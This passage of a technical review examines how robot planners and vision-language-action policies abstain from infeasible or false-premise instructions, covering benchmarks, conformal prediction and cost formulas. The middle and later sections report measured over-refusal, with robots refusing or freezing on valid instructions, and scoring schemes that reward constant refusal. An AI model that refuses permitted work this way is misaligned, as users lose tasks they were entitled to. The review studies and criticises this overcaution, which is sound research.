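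Smaller groups of replies involved elaborate workarounds. When asked about a property the robot can't sense, for example, the planner proposed squeezing the object to feel whether it was soft (188 replies in this group). When told not to touch a cup, it proposed pushing the cup with a cloth (137 replies). In 90 replies, it substituted a lookalike, such as a toy apple for a real one, without asking whether the user would accept it. The counts are only a rough guide because the groups overlap in meaning, since a reply that invents a target is also overconfident.

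The 287 replies that proposed a search are harder to call failures. In one of them, the planner proposed scanning the desk for a missing note and picking it up once found. "Missing" means only that the note isn't in the photograph, and according to the prompt the robot can move around locally, so looking for the note is a reasonable plan.

The scoring treats such plans inconsistently. An automatic judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, classifies each reply as abstaining or acting. Under its instructions, "I would first look for..." counts as abstaining, but a conditional plan to complete the task counts as acting. A planner that offers to look for the note therefore passes, while one that adds "and then pick it up" may fail, even though both robots would start by searching.

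Apart from that, the judge was accurate. Four people independently labelled 200 replies, agreed unanimously on 180 and settled the rest by discussion. The judge found 51 of the 53 abstentions and wrongly labelled three of the 147 actions as abstentions. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between 39.0% and 9.2%, but they could account for much of the 2.6% on ambiguous instructions.

### Why a prompt changes planners but not policies

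Yeke and colleagues then changed the prompt for two of the models and tested them on 1,000 of the instructions. A defensive prompt stated that abstaining is valid and listed reasons for it. Another prompt gave one example of each kind of bad instruction and one of a valid instruction.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Defensive | 90.8% | 88.3% |
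| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The models could evidently detect most of these faults once the prompt mentioned them. But the reasons in the defensive prompt match the benchmark's categories almost one for one, so the prompt would probably help a robot less with faults it doesn't describe. The prompt with examples also told the model that it may abstain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

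Prompts had no such effect on VLA policies, as Jang and colleagues found with their warning not to move. Part of the explanation is that a planner can output text, including refusals, while most policies can output only movements. The planner also learned to write refusals long before anyone connected it to a robot.

Robot training can also erase abilities the underlying language model had. *Ask-to-Clarify* describes a small vision-language model that learned to ask about ambiguous instructions. The model lost its ability to hold the dialogue when the researchers then trained even part of it on arm movements, and kept it only when they froze the language model and trained the other components.

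Jiang and colleagues found that a policy can process a changed target without acting on it. They didn't test warnings, but a phrase such as "do not move" could likewise change the network's internal activity without affecting the robot's movement.

The planner and policy experiments aren't closely matched. Jang and colleagues tried one short sentence about missing tasks, while the defensive prompt covers many kinds of fault. RoboAbstention also scores text without running a robot. Even so, the result rose from 18.2% to 93.6% in one experiment and didn't change in the other, and that difference is too large to attribute to wording.

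Prompting a planner works less well if the model is small. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, prompting Qwen2-VL to detect ambiguity and ask questions worked well for the 72-billion-parameter version, but the 2-billion-parameter version did much worse at refusing when the target was missing. After training on dialogues, the small model matched the large one without any special prompt.

### Which response fits which problem

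The right next step after a robot abstains depends on what information is missing and who has it. If there are two mugs on the table, only the user knows which one they want, so the robot should ask. If the mug may be in the cupboard, the user may not know either, but the robot can look. If the instruction is to put a keyboard inside a cup, no further information would make the task possible, so the robot should explain the problem and stop. If the mug is missing but a glass is in view, the robot can suggest the glass.

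RoboAbstention counts abstaining, asking and searching as the same correct answer. To choose between them, a planner needs to estimate how uncertain it is and identify what it is uncertain about.

### Asking only when the planner is unsure

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the basis for much of the later work on when a robot should ask. KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. A language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and proposes four next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here", and asks the model which option is correct. The model's probabilities for the five letters serve as its confidence in the options.

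Language models are often confidently wrong, so these probabilities can't be taken at face value. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold based on past cases with known answers. Let $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ be the probability that the model gave to the correct option $y_i$ in past case $x_i$. The score

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

is high when the model gave the correct option little probability. With $N$ past cases and an acceptable failure rate $\varepsilon$, let $\hat q$ be the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. In a new case $x$, the robot keeps every option whose probability is high enough:

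$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

If $C(x)$ contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 20% and, in nine past cases, the model gave the correct options probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The scores run from 0.05 to 0.90, and the formula selects position $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$. The eighth score is 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30.

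Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model scores the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set, and the robot asks which one the user means. If the user instead says "the plastic bowl" and the model scores that option 0.90, the robot goes ahead without asking.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine past ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the ten positions in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest past score, and when it is, the set includes the correct option. This holds no matter how poor the model's probabilities are, but with poorer probabilities the set contains more options and the robot asks more often.

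For a plan with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each past plan by its least confident correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan. They used 400 past cases and adjusted the threshold to give 99% confidence that the guarantee holds with the particular cases they collected.

In a test of KnowNo, a real arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the planner knew. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed the task in 74% of 50 trials. It asked for help at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total, the robot asked for help at 72% of the steps to achieve the same planning success. A robot that never asked completed the task only 38% of the time.

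The method's guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution. On a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the plan was correct in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes an accurate description of the scene, a policy that can execute the chosen plan, and a person who answers faithfully.

### When no listed option is feasible

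KnowNo has no separate option for an instruction that can't be carried out, so it can represent a false premise only through option E. If the user asks for the red mug and the model proposes the blue mug, a glass and two other objects, the correct answer is E. When E is in the set, the person is supposed to supply the action that the robot failed to list. This works if the robot overlooked a feasible action, such as opening the cupboard, but if there is no red mug anywhere, the person has no correct action to supply.

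If the set doesn't contain the correct option, the person halts the robot, but this safeguard works only if the robot asks. In the example above, if the model gives the blue mug 0.80 and E only 0.10, the set contains just the blue mug, and the robot fetches it without asking.

The guarantee permits this kind of error because it applies to the average over all cases. Suppose 5% of instructions have false premises and the acceptable failure rate is 15%. The robot could mishandle every false premise and still meet its target, as long as it failed on at most about 10.5% of the other instructions. To get a guarantee for false premises, a builder would have to calibrate on them separately, with enough past examples of each kind.

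Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the policy can do whatever the planner chooses. The policy first proposes ten possible movement sequences. A world model predicts where each would lead, and a vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". Another model then assigns a probability to each distinct outcome and to "none of the above", and conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of these options.

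If the set contains a single outcome, the robot carries out the matching movement. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movement by hand, and the policy learns from the correction. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene for 6% of the movement steps, compared with 16% under an older method in which the robot requests help whenever several copies of the policy disagree.

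An instruction with a false premise would probably lead the robot to make the wrong request. If there is no cup on the table, none of the ten movements can succeed, so the set should contain only "none of the above", and the robot would ask for a demonstration that nobody can give. Yuan and colleagues tested the option on feasible instructions for which the policy proposed no suitable movement. The robot can't distinguish a missing skill from a missing object using the proposed movements alone, so it would also need to check whether the object is there.

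Their experiments also complicate the finding that reasoning makes models less cautious. When the verifying model reasoned step by step before rating the options, it often overestimated the ambiguity, and with some methods the robot asked a question in nearly every case. The task and models differ from those in RoboAbstention. The results probably differ because a list of options shows the model the alternatives, while an open request for a plan rewards it for finding one that works.

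### Telling unclear commands from infeasible ones

In *CLARA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) try to separate the two problems that KnowNo's option E combines. Their system classifies commands as clear, ambiguous or infeasible. It asks a language model for the robot's next action 15 times, varying the selection of example tasks in the prompt and the order of the objects. If the command is clear, the answers should stay the same.

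To measure the spread, the system converts the key word of each answer into a vector and averages the distances between all pairs. In a shortened example, the model gives three answers to "pick a block": the yellow, the red and the blue block. The distances between the pairs are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, so the average is about 2.2. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system asks the model whether the robot is able to do the task. If the model answers "yes", the system classifies the command as ambiguous and writes a question for the user; otherwise it classifies the command as infeasible.

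With InstructGPT, an early language model, the system correctly classified 71.0% of commands in a dataset of about 5,200. The same model was correct on 53.2% when asked directly for one of the three labels. On a real robot that handed objects to people, the system was correct in 16 of 18 trials (89%).

Checking for ambiguity before feasibility can miss false premises, because a command reaches the feasibility check only if the model's answers vary. If a user asks for a safe that isn't there and the model picks the jar all 15 times, the spread is zero and the command counts as clear. Consistent answers show only that the model has one interpretation, which may be wrong.

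Most of the published infeasible commands also concern the robot's abilities, such as asking a robot that can only hand things over to wipe the desk. When a cooking robot was told to clean the kitchen after cooking a meal with bacon and banana, the system mislabelled the infeasible command as ambiguous. Park and colleagues attribute this to the familiar cooking words. They also note that when the robot needs an object it hasn't seen yet, the system treats the command as ambiguous and asks the user, even if looking around would resolve the uncertainty.

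### Robot policies that ask questions

KnowNo and CLARA both rely on a separate system to carry out the chosen action. *Ask-to-Clarify* handles both conversation and movement in one model. Its planner, based on Qwen2-VL, passes its internal representation of the final instruction to a motor component. Special tokens control the exchange: one marks the instruction as ambiguous, which pauses the arm and produces a question, and another marks it as resolved. The planner then outputs a token to act or, if the target is missing or the action is unsafe, a token to reject the instruction.

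The researchers generated 1,150 dialogues from images of the robot's workspace and checked them by hand. They tested the system on a real arm with 11 tasks and 20 trials for each. In one task, the instruction was "put the fruit on the plate", and the robot had to find out whether the user meant the apple, the peach or the orange. The system succeeded in 82.7% of trials. The policy $\pi_0$, which received the full instruction from the start, succeeded in 79.1%, and a 72-billion-parameter planner combined with $\pi_0$ succeeded in 78.2%. With 220 trials per system, differences this small could be due to chance. It is clearer that having to ask first lowered the system's success rate little, if at all.

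The researchers report that the planner consistently refused when the target was missing. They present this as a test of the dialogue, and the 82.7% figure comes from tasks whose targets were all on the table. The planner resolves ambiguity before checking whether the target is there, so a user might say which mug they want, only to learn that the robot can't see it. This could be frustrating, and a question that lists the mugs in view would avoid it.

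### When one image cannot settle the matter

All of these systems decide from what the camera currently shows. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a robot that explores its surroundings for something suitable when a person says "I'm thirsty". A robot that searches also needs to know when it has looked enough to conclude that the object isn't there, and *VLN-NF* tests this.

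In this benchmark, a simulated robot moves between fixed viewpoints in scanned buildings. It has to reach the room named in the instruction, search it, and end by reporting FOUND or NOT-FOUND. For half of the instructions, a language model chose an object that could plausibly be in that room but isn't.

The main score, REV-SPL, is the average of a product over all episodes. For episode $i$, the product simplifies to

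$$R_i \cdot D_i \cdot C_i \cdot \frac{\min(p_i, \ell_i)}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

$R_i$ is 1 if the robot reached the room, and $D_i$ is 1 if its final answer was correct; each is 0 otherwise. $C_i$ is the share of the room's objects that came into view. $p_i$ is the length of the robot's path inside the room, and $\ell_i$ is the length of a reference path. The fraction is the shorter of these lengths divided by the longer, so the score drops if the robot searches too little or too much.

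Suppose the reference path is 10 metres long. A robot that walks 4 metres, sees 60% of the objects and correctly answers NOT-FOUND scores $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. One that walks 20 metres and sees everything scores 0.5. The first robot's lower score reflects that it was right partly by luck.

The formula as published also applies to feasible instructions, where it makes less sense. A robot that sees the lamp from the doorway and immediately answers FOUND has done what the user wanted, but it loses most of its points because it has seen little of the room.

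The simplest approach is to give an existing navigation model a NOT-FOUND action and train it to imitate the reference paths. When DUET was trained this way, it tended to give up too early, and it saw only 69.5% of the room's objects on average. Many different routes through a room are reasonable, and the demonstrations don't mark when a search is complete, so the model learns that searches end without learning what has to happen first.

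The researchers' own method, ROAM, first uses a version of DUET trained only to reach rooms to take the robot to the right one. A language model then chooses where to go next from written descriptions of the views, while an object detector looks for the target. Because language models are poor at judging space from descriptions, another component estimates how far the robot could move in each direction before hitting something. The language model is prompted to answer "not found" only after it has explored the whole room.

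| Method | Objects seen | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET with NOT-FOUND | 69.5% | 53.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| NavGPT | 59.1% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| MapGPT | 63.3% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with marked images | 80.9% | 39.4% | 22.0% | 1.5% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 58.6% | 37.6% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 82.8% | 62.6% | 41.4% | 5.6% |

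Even the best methods did badly. When they reached the room, ROAM with GPT-3.5 answered correctly about 64% of the time ($37.6/58.6$) and DUET 63%, while guessing would give about 50%. ROAM's lead in REV-SPL therefore comes mostly from reaching more rooms and searching them in a way closer to the reference, and much less from better judgement about whether the object is there.

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers overall, but its paths inside the room were more than twice as long as GPT-3.5's, which lowered its score. The longer paths would be worth it for a robot looking for someone's medication.

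Some wrong answers had little to do with judging absence. When ROAM with GPT-3.5 answered NOT-FOUND although the object was there, it had failed to reach the right room in 55.7% of cases, had trouble recognizing the object in 31.0%, and had controlled the search poorly in 13.3%. If the robot reported where it looked, users could easily spot when it had missed the right room. For example, a user who hears "I didn't find a stool in the kitchen" would know that the robot never got to the laundry room.

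The episode ends after NOT-FOUND. The researchers leave asking the user and searching elsewhere to future work, so nobody has yet used this benchmark to test whether a robot can choose well between the two.

### Suggesting a substitute or asking an open question

Once the robot finds that the object is missing, it can suggest something else, as IVA does with "Do you mean jar?", or ask what the user would like instead. A suggestion is quicker to answer and shows what the robot has recognized, but it can lead the user to the wrong object. A user who half remembers what is on the table may say yes because the suggestion seems reliable, and a distracted user may say yes to end the conversation.

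Which is better depends on how often the suggestion is right and how much a wrong one costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the suggestion is what the user wants, and $r$ the chance that the user accepts it when it isn't. Answering yes or no takes time $c_1$, answering an open question takes $c_2$, and a wrong object costs $L$ to put right. If the robot makes a suggestion first and asks an open question only after a no, the expected cost is

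$$c_1 + (1-p)(1-r)\,c_2 + (1-p)\,r\,L$$

compared with $c_2$ for an open question straight away, assuming that the open question always gets a correct answer.

Suppose a user takes 2 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 10 to answer an open one, wrongly accepts one bad suggestion in ten, and loses a minute when the robot fetches the wrong object. Suggesting an object first takes 6.5 seconds on average if 70% of suggestions are right, which is faster than asking the open question, but 12.5 seconds if only 30% are right. If fetching the wrong object does damage equivalent to a ten-minute delay, the robot should ask the open question even when 70% of its suggestions are right, because suggesting first would then average the equivalent of 22.7 seconds.

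Neither $p$ nor $r$ is known for any of these systems. Hsieh and colleagues scored IVA's suggestions without real users, and Ren and colleagues assume that people always choose correctly from the options. A trial in which people gave a robot mistaken instructions and then answered its questions could measure both.

KnowNo's list of options suggests a compromise. The robot could reply, "I don't see a safe. There is a jar and a box here. Do you want one of those, or something else?" The user can answer this almost as quickly as a single suggestion, and can easily say no. The reply also avoids implying that the robot knows what the user meant.

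## What refusal costs on instructions that can be carried out

When a robot wrongly objects to an instruction, the user loses only a few seconds if it asks a question such as "Do you mean the jar?", but loses the whole task if it silently holds still. The extra training or prompt text used to add refusal can also make the policy worse at the tasks it accepts.

### When refusal pays for itself

Let $q$ be the share of instructions that are infeasible, $d$ the share of those on which the robot abstains, $f$ the false-rejection rate, and $s$ the success rate on the valid instructions it accepts. Acting on an infeasible instruction costs $W$, and needlessly refusing a valid one costs $R$. Suppose that a failed attempt at a valid task also costs $R$, since the user ends up without the result either way, and that a justified refusal costs nothing. The average cost per instruction is then

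$$C = q(1-d)W + (1-q)\,[1-(1-f)s]\,R$$

A policy that never refuses, and succeeds on valid instructions at the rate $s_0$, costs

$$C_0 = qW + (1-q)(1-s_0)R$$

Refusal pays when $C$ is below $C_0$, which happens when

$$\frac{W}{R} > \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{s_0-(1-f)s}{d}$$

The numerator of the last fraction is the total drop in success on valid instructions, whether it comes from refusals or from clumsier movement.

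Suppose a robot with a refusal mechanism refuses 90% of infeasible instructions and 5% of valid ones, and completes 90% of the valid ones it attempts, with or without the mechanism. If 2% of instructions are infeasible, then out of 1,000 instructions the robot refuses 18 of the 20 infeasible ones. It also refuses 49 of the 980 valid ones, 44 of which it would have completed. The mechanism is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong action is at least 2.45 times as harmful as losing a task the robot would have completed. If half of the instructions are infeasible, the mechanism prevents 450 wrong actions and loses about 22 tasks, so the threshold falls to 0.05 times.

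Even a small loss in skill raises the break-even ratio. If the mechanism also lowers success on accepted instructions from 90% to 85%, the ratio at 2% doubles to about 5.

A low share of infeasible instructions also lowers the share of refusals that are justified. *Pre-VLA* (2026) describes a checker that judges action chunks instead of instructions. It caught 98% of invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones, and 72% of the chunks it rejected were invalid. Those figures imply that about 11% of the test chunks were invalid. If 2% had been invalid, a checker with the same error rates would have been right in only 29% of its rejections.

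### Success before and after

The table shows success on valid instructions without and with each mechanism. The figures are percentages, except for RationalVLA's, which are the average number of tasks completed out of five. Hou and colleagues report only the drops for their premise-check prompt, so the "with" values in those rows are the "without" values minus the reported drops.

| Mechanism | Policy | Without | With | Change |
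|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to object in words | IVA, against LLARVA | 38.67 | 42.67 | +4.0 |
| Rejection token | RationalVLA, familiar wording | 3.35 | 3.53 | +0.18 |
| Rejection token | RationalVLA, new wording | 1.42 | 2.48 | +1.06 |
| Premise-check prompt | OpenVLA | 78.7 | 58.5 | −20.2 |
| Premise-check prompt | $\pi_0$-FAST | 83.4 | 44.6 | −38.8 |
| Warning not to move | GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5 | 88.0 | −4.5 |
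| Warning not to move | GR00T N1.7, official | 96.0 | 94.5 | −1.5 |
| Warning not to move | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| Warning not to move | SmolVLA | 75.5 | 1.0 | −74.5 |
| Warning not to move | Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 82.0 | −13.5 |
| Warning not to move | Evo-1 | 92.0 | 80.0 | −12.0 |
| Gate on the first movement | GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5 | 91.5 | −1.0 |
| Gate on the first movement | GR00T N1.7, official | 96.0 | 97.0 | +1.0 |
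| Gate on the first movement | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.0 | 73.5 | −22.5 |
| Gate on the first movement | SmolVLA | 75.5 | 67.5 | −8.0 |
| Gate on the first movement | Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Gate on the first movement | Evo-1 | 92.0 | 87.5 | −4.5 |
| Hold-still training, seed 0 | GR00T N1.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | +2.5 |
| Hold-still training, seed 1 | GR00T N1.7 | 92.5 | 91.5 | −1.0 |
| Hold-still training, seed 2 | GR00T N1.7 | 92.5 | 94.0 | +1.5 |

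Changes of a point or two mean little. The official GR00T checkpoint's one-point gain must be chance, because the gate can only hold the arm or let the policy run. Chance probably also explains part of SmolVLA's 8-point loss, because Jang and colleagues found that the gate wrongly held at most 5% of valid instructions on every checkpoint except $\pi_{0.5}$. The $\pi_{0.5}$ loss is real, since the gate held 22.0% of its valid instructions.

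The warning never stopped an arm on any checkpoint, so no value of $W/R$ can justify even its small losses. For other mechanisms, the formula gives the following break-even values of $W/R$. The "prevented" column shows the share of "do something" inputs on which the gate held the arm or, for the premise-check prompt, the drop in completion of the original task under conflict.

| Mechanism and policy | Prevented | Break-even, 2% infeasible | Break-even, 50% infeasible |
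|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, GR00T N1.7 fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Gate, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 89.5% | 12 | 0.25 |
| Premise-check prompt, $\pi_0$-FAST | 20.8 points | 91 | 1.9 |
| Premise-check prompt, OpenVLA | 5.4 points | 183 | 3.7 |

The gate rows apply only to inputs that specify no task. Nobody has measured the gate's $d$ for instructions with false premises, and it may be close to zero. The prompt rows overstate the prompt's benefit, because an arm that fails to complete the original task may still have knocked something over while trying.

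Song and colleagues compare different architectures in the RationalVLA rows, so a larger gain from the added language model could hide a drop in performance from refusal training.

### Does IVA lose nothing?

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that IVA handles false premises without significantly degrading its general competence. IVA completed 96 of 225 valid rollouts and the baseline 87. If the rollouts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

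$$\sqrt{\frac{0.427 \times 0.573}{225} + \frac{0.387 \times 0.613}{225}} = 0.046$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.1 to +13.1 points. The data are compatible with a loss of five points as well as with a large gain. A five-point loss would put the break-even ratio at about 2.5 when 2% of instructions are infeasible, using IVA's average detection rate of 97.8%. Narrowing the interval to two points either side would take about 4,600 rollouts per model.

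The interval accounts only for random variation across the 225 test episodes. Hsieh and colleagues used one seed, so we can't tell how much the result would vary between training runs. They give ranges of ±8.34 and ±8.55 points for the two success rates but don't say what those ranges represent.

Results vary a lot from task to task. The table also includes the rates that *LLARVA* reports for the same tasks and IVA's combined score, all in percent.

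| Task | Published LLARVA | IVA's baseline | IVA | IVA's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take meat off grill | 80 | 4 | 16 | 58 |
| Open drawer | 60 | 40 | 32 | 61 |
| Push buttons | 56 | 32 | 36 | 68 |
| Put money in safe | 44 | 40 | 28 | 64 |
| Reach and drag | 52 | 44 | 60 | 80 |
| Slide block | 100 | 88 | 92 | 96 |
| Sweep to dustpan | 84 | 60 | 88 | 94 |
| Turn tap | 56 | 40 | 32 | 61 |
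| Close jar | 28 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Average | 62.2 | 38.7 | 42.7 | 70.2 |

Success rose on five tasks, fell on three and stayed at zero on one, for a net gain of nine successes. Sweeping accounts for seven of them. Excluding that task, IVA succeeds in 37% of rollouts and the baseline in 36%. On the three tasks where performance got worse, successes fell from 30 of 75 rollouts to 23. With 25 rollouts per task, chance could explain most of these gains and losses.

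The weak baseline also makes a loss harder to detect. It never closes the jar, so false-premise training can't lower that success rate, and it takes the meat off the grill only once in 25 attempts, so that rate can barely fall. IVA beats the published LLARVA rates on only two tasks, and its average is almost 20 points lower. The missing pre-training stage can't explain the whole gap, because *LLARVA* reports 40% on the grill task even without that stage, ten times the baseline's rate. A fairer test would add false-premise training to a model that performs as well as the published one.

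The success rate also doesn't show how often IVA refused a valid instruction. Hsieh and colleagues don't report how many of the 129 failed rollouts with valid instructions were false objections and how many were failed attempts at the task. IVA predicts one action per call, so it could wrongly object at any point during a task. If it did so on one call in 200 and a rollout took 100 calls, about 39% of rollouts would contain at least one false objection.

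### Scores that reward constant refusal

IVA's combined score is the average of its detection rate and its success rate on valid instructions. On the jar task, these are 100% and 0%, so IVA scores 50% without ever completing the task. A robot that answered every instruction with "I don't see that. Do you mean jar?" would also score 50%. If it named the right object for each task, this robot would beat the LLARVA baseline on all nine tasks, because the baseline's combined score never exceeds 44%.

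A harmonic mean avoids this. *Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of refusal in vision-language models, uses the MB-Score, which combines the refusal rate on out-of-scope questions, $RR$, with the over-refusal rate on in-scope ones, $ORR$:

$$\text{MB-Score} = \frac{2\,RR\,(1-ORR)}{RR+(1-ORR)}$$

A policy that refuses every instruction has an $ORR$ of 1 and scores zero. If the score used success on valid instructions instead of $1-ORR$, IVA would score 0% on the jar task and 28% on the grill task, rather than 50% and 58%.

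But a harmonic mean still doesn't show which error the robot makes more often. A robot that refuses 90% of infeasible instructions and accepts 60% of valid ones scores 72%, and so does one that refuses 60% and accepts 90%. The first would be frustrating in a kitchen where people rarely ask for missing objects, while the second might be dangerous where a wrong movement can injure someone.

RoboAbstention tests no valid instructions, so it is unclear how many ordinary requests a planner would refuse under the prompts that Yeke and colleagues used to raise abstention from 18.2% to 93.6%. The only executable instruction in its appendix is an example inside a prompt, a request to pick up a blue sponge next to a sink.

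The formula gives a limit on needless refusals. If 2% of instructions are infeasible and a wrong action is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, raising detection by 75.4 points is worthwhile only if it lowers success on valid instructions by less than about 15 points. Errors seen elsewhere suggest that a policy could exceed this limit. In He and Chen's test with photographs, prompted models rejected 31.6% of the answerable questions.

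Yeke and colleagues could add valid instructions with little extra work. Their pipeline already lists the visible objects that a robot could lift, so a program could fill the template "pick up the [colour] [object]" with a listed object that is unique in the photograph. Each photograph would then have both valid and infeasible instructions, written in the same style.

### Where the losses come from

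Extra text can lower a policy's success rate, whatever the text means. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) appended two ordinary words to LIBERO instructions, and one model's success rate fell by 76.0 points. They also removed irrelevant text, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", that another benchmark adds to most of its instructions. Success rates rose by 17.7 to 51.7 points for two versions of SmolVLA, depending on the version and suite, but changed by at most 8.2 points for eight other models.

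SmolVLA's drop from 75.5% to 1.0% under the warning not to move may therefore have little to do with refusal. To find out, Jang and colleagues would have to compare the warning with a neutral sentence of the same length.

A threshold causes losses on valid instructions when the mechanism's measurements for valid and invalid inputs overlap. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the gate's distances for valid instructions overlap with those for "xxx", and about a quarter of the valid instructions fall near or below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would let more valid instructions through, but it would also let through more "xxx" inputs, 34.0% of which already pass. Jang and colleagues set the threshold from the policy's random variation alone. A builder who knew how much harm each kind of error does could choose a better compromise, but no threshold would separate the two groups completely.

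Unfamiliar wording can look like a false premise. Song and colleagues report that LLaVA, when used as a gatekeeper, sometimes confused new phrasings of valid instructions with defective ones. They don't report how often it rejected valid instructions as a result.

Policies that have no way to refuse also fail on new wording, so these failures are hard to separate from those caused by refusal. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) renamed an object in the instruction and made it heavier. SmolVLA's success fell from 71% to 12% and OpenVLA's from 81% to 49%. Renaming the object without changing its weight lowered success nearly as much. $\pi_{0.5}$ stayed within 5 points of its original success in every version of this test. If a policy like SmolVLA gained a refusal mechanism, a test with new wording would have to count refusals separately from these failures.

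In some systems, text and movement depend on the same weights, so training for one can make the other worse. In Leap-VLA, weighting text heavily during training made the policy much worse at feasible tasks. Yang and colleagues place the written reasoning after the prompt, where it cannot change the features that the movement component reads from the prompt. The damage must therefore have come from training's effect on the shared weights, not from writing the text at run time.

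Further training can also make a policy forget skills that the usual test doesn't measure. Ide and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on individual LIBERO tasks, then moved the target object 4 to 12 cm to places where another policy usually succeeded. On one task, success stayed at 100.0% in the standard positions but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% in the new ones. Success in the new positions fell in all 21 combinations of task and training recipe. Training on the benchmark's own human demonstrations reduced success less, by an average of 6.6 percentage points in the new positions and 0.9 in the standard ones.

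Although none of that training involved refusal, the results show why a stable score in familiar positions is weak evidence that a policy has kept its skills. Jang and colleagues tested their hold-still policies from LIBERO's standard starting states, so they could have missed a loss that appears when objects are moved. Their control policy was fine-tuned the same way but without the hold-still examples, so testing it and the hold-still policies with moved objects would show whether those examples add to the forgetting.

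Replacing some movement examples with refusals seems to do little harm by itself. About 15% of the training samples for the hold-still policies had no movement to imitate, but success on valid instructions changed by −1.0 to +2.5 points.

Models that only produce text can also decline too often. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, two of the trained versions declined a fifth of valid images, while another declined almost none. A robot that searches can similarly give up too early, as *VLN-NF* found when it added a NOT-FOUND action to a navigation model.

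### Could refusal data improve a policy?

Refusal data contain more varied language than ordinary demonstrations, and training on them encourages the model to compare the instruction with the scene. RationalVLA's lead is much larger with new wording than with familiar wording, which is consistent with better language understanding, but the added language model could produce that pattern without any refusal data. Glossop and colleagues' gains came from varied instructions that were all feasible, so any benefit of refusal data may come from the variety of the instructions rather than from the refusals.

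The best-controlled experiment comes from image editing. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a model trained on pairs of feasible and infeasible editing requests. It refused 93.0% of the infeasible requests and only 0.8% of the feasible ones. A control had the same starting point and number of training steps but saw only the 38,224 feasible examples. It refused 0.3% of the infeasible requests, which shows that the first model learned to refuse from the infeasible examples.

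The content of the refusals also mattered. When the researchers replaced the specific reasons in the training data with generic refusals, the model became worse at refusing and at carrying out feasible edits, where its success rate fell to 66.3%. Explaining what is wrong may teach a model more about the picture than giving a stock apology does. RationalVLA was trained on stock apologies, so a similar comparison would be worth running on a robot.

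### What a fair report would contain

The main comparison should be between two copies of one policy, trained from the same starting point for the same number of steps, with refusal examples in only one copy's training data. Both copies should attempt the same valid tasks from the same starting states. When a prompt is used to produce refusals, the control is the same policy with neutral text of equal length in place of that prompt. Several training runs are needed because the three hold-still policies differed greatly in how still they held.

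The valid instructions should be as unfamiliar in wording as the infeasible ones, and some should place objects where the demonstrations did not. Other settings should stay fixed. When Ide and colleagues let $\pi_{0.5}$ execute 10 actions between camera images instead of 50, its success on LIBERO-Object rose from 85.7% to 98.2%. This change is larger than many of the refusal effects above.

The results should divide rollouts on valid instructions into those the robot completed, attempted but failed, and refused. It would also help to know how often the policy without the refusal mechanism completes the tasks that the policy with it refuses, because the user loses little when the robot refuses a task it would have failed.

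Researchers should decide before the test how large a loss they would accept, then run enough rollouts to rule out a larger one. If the mechanism has a threshold, they should report both error rates at several settings. Readers could then use the formula with their own share of infeasible instructions and the weight they give each type of error. For example, a warehouse where software issues every command would need a different setting from a kitchen with small children.
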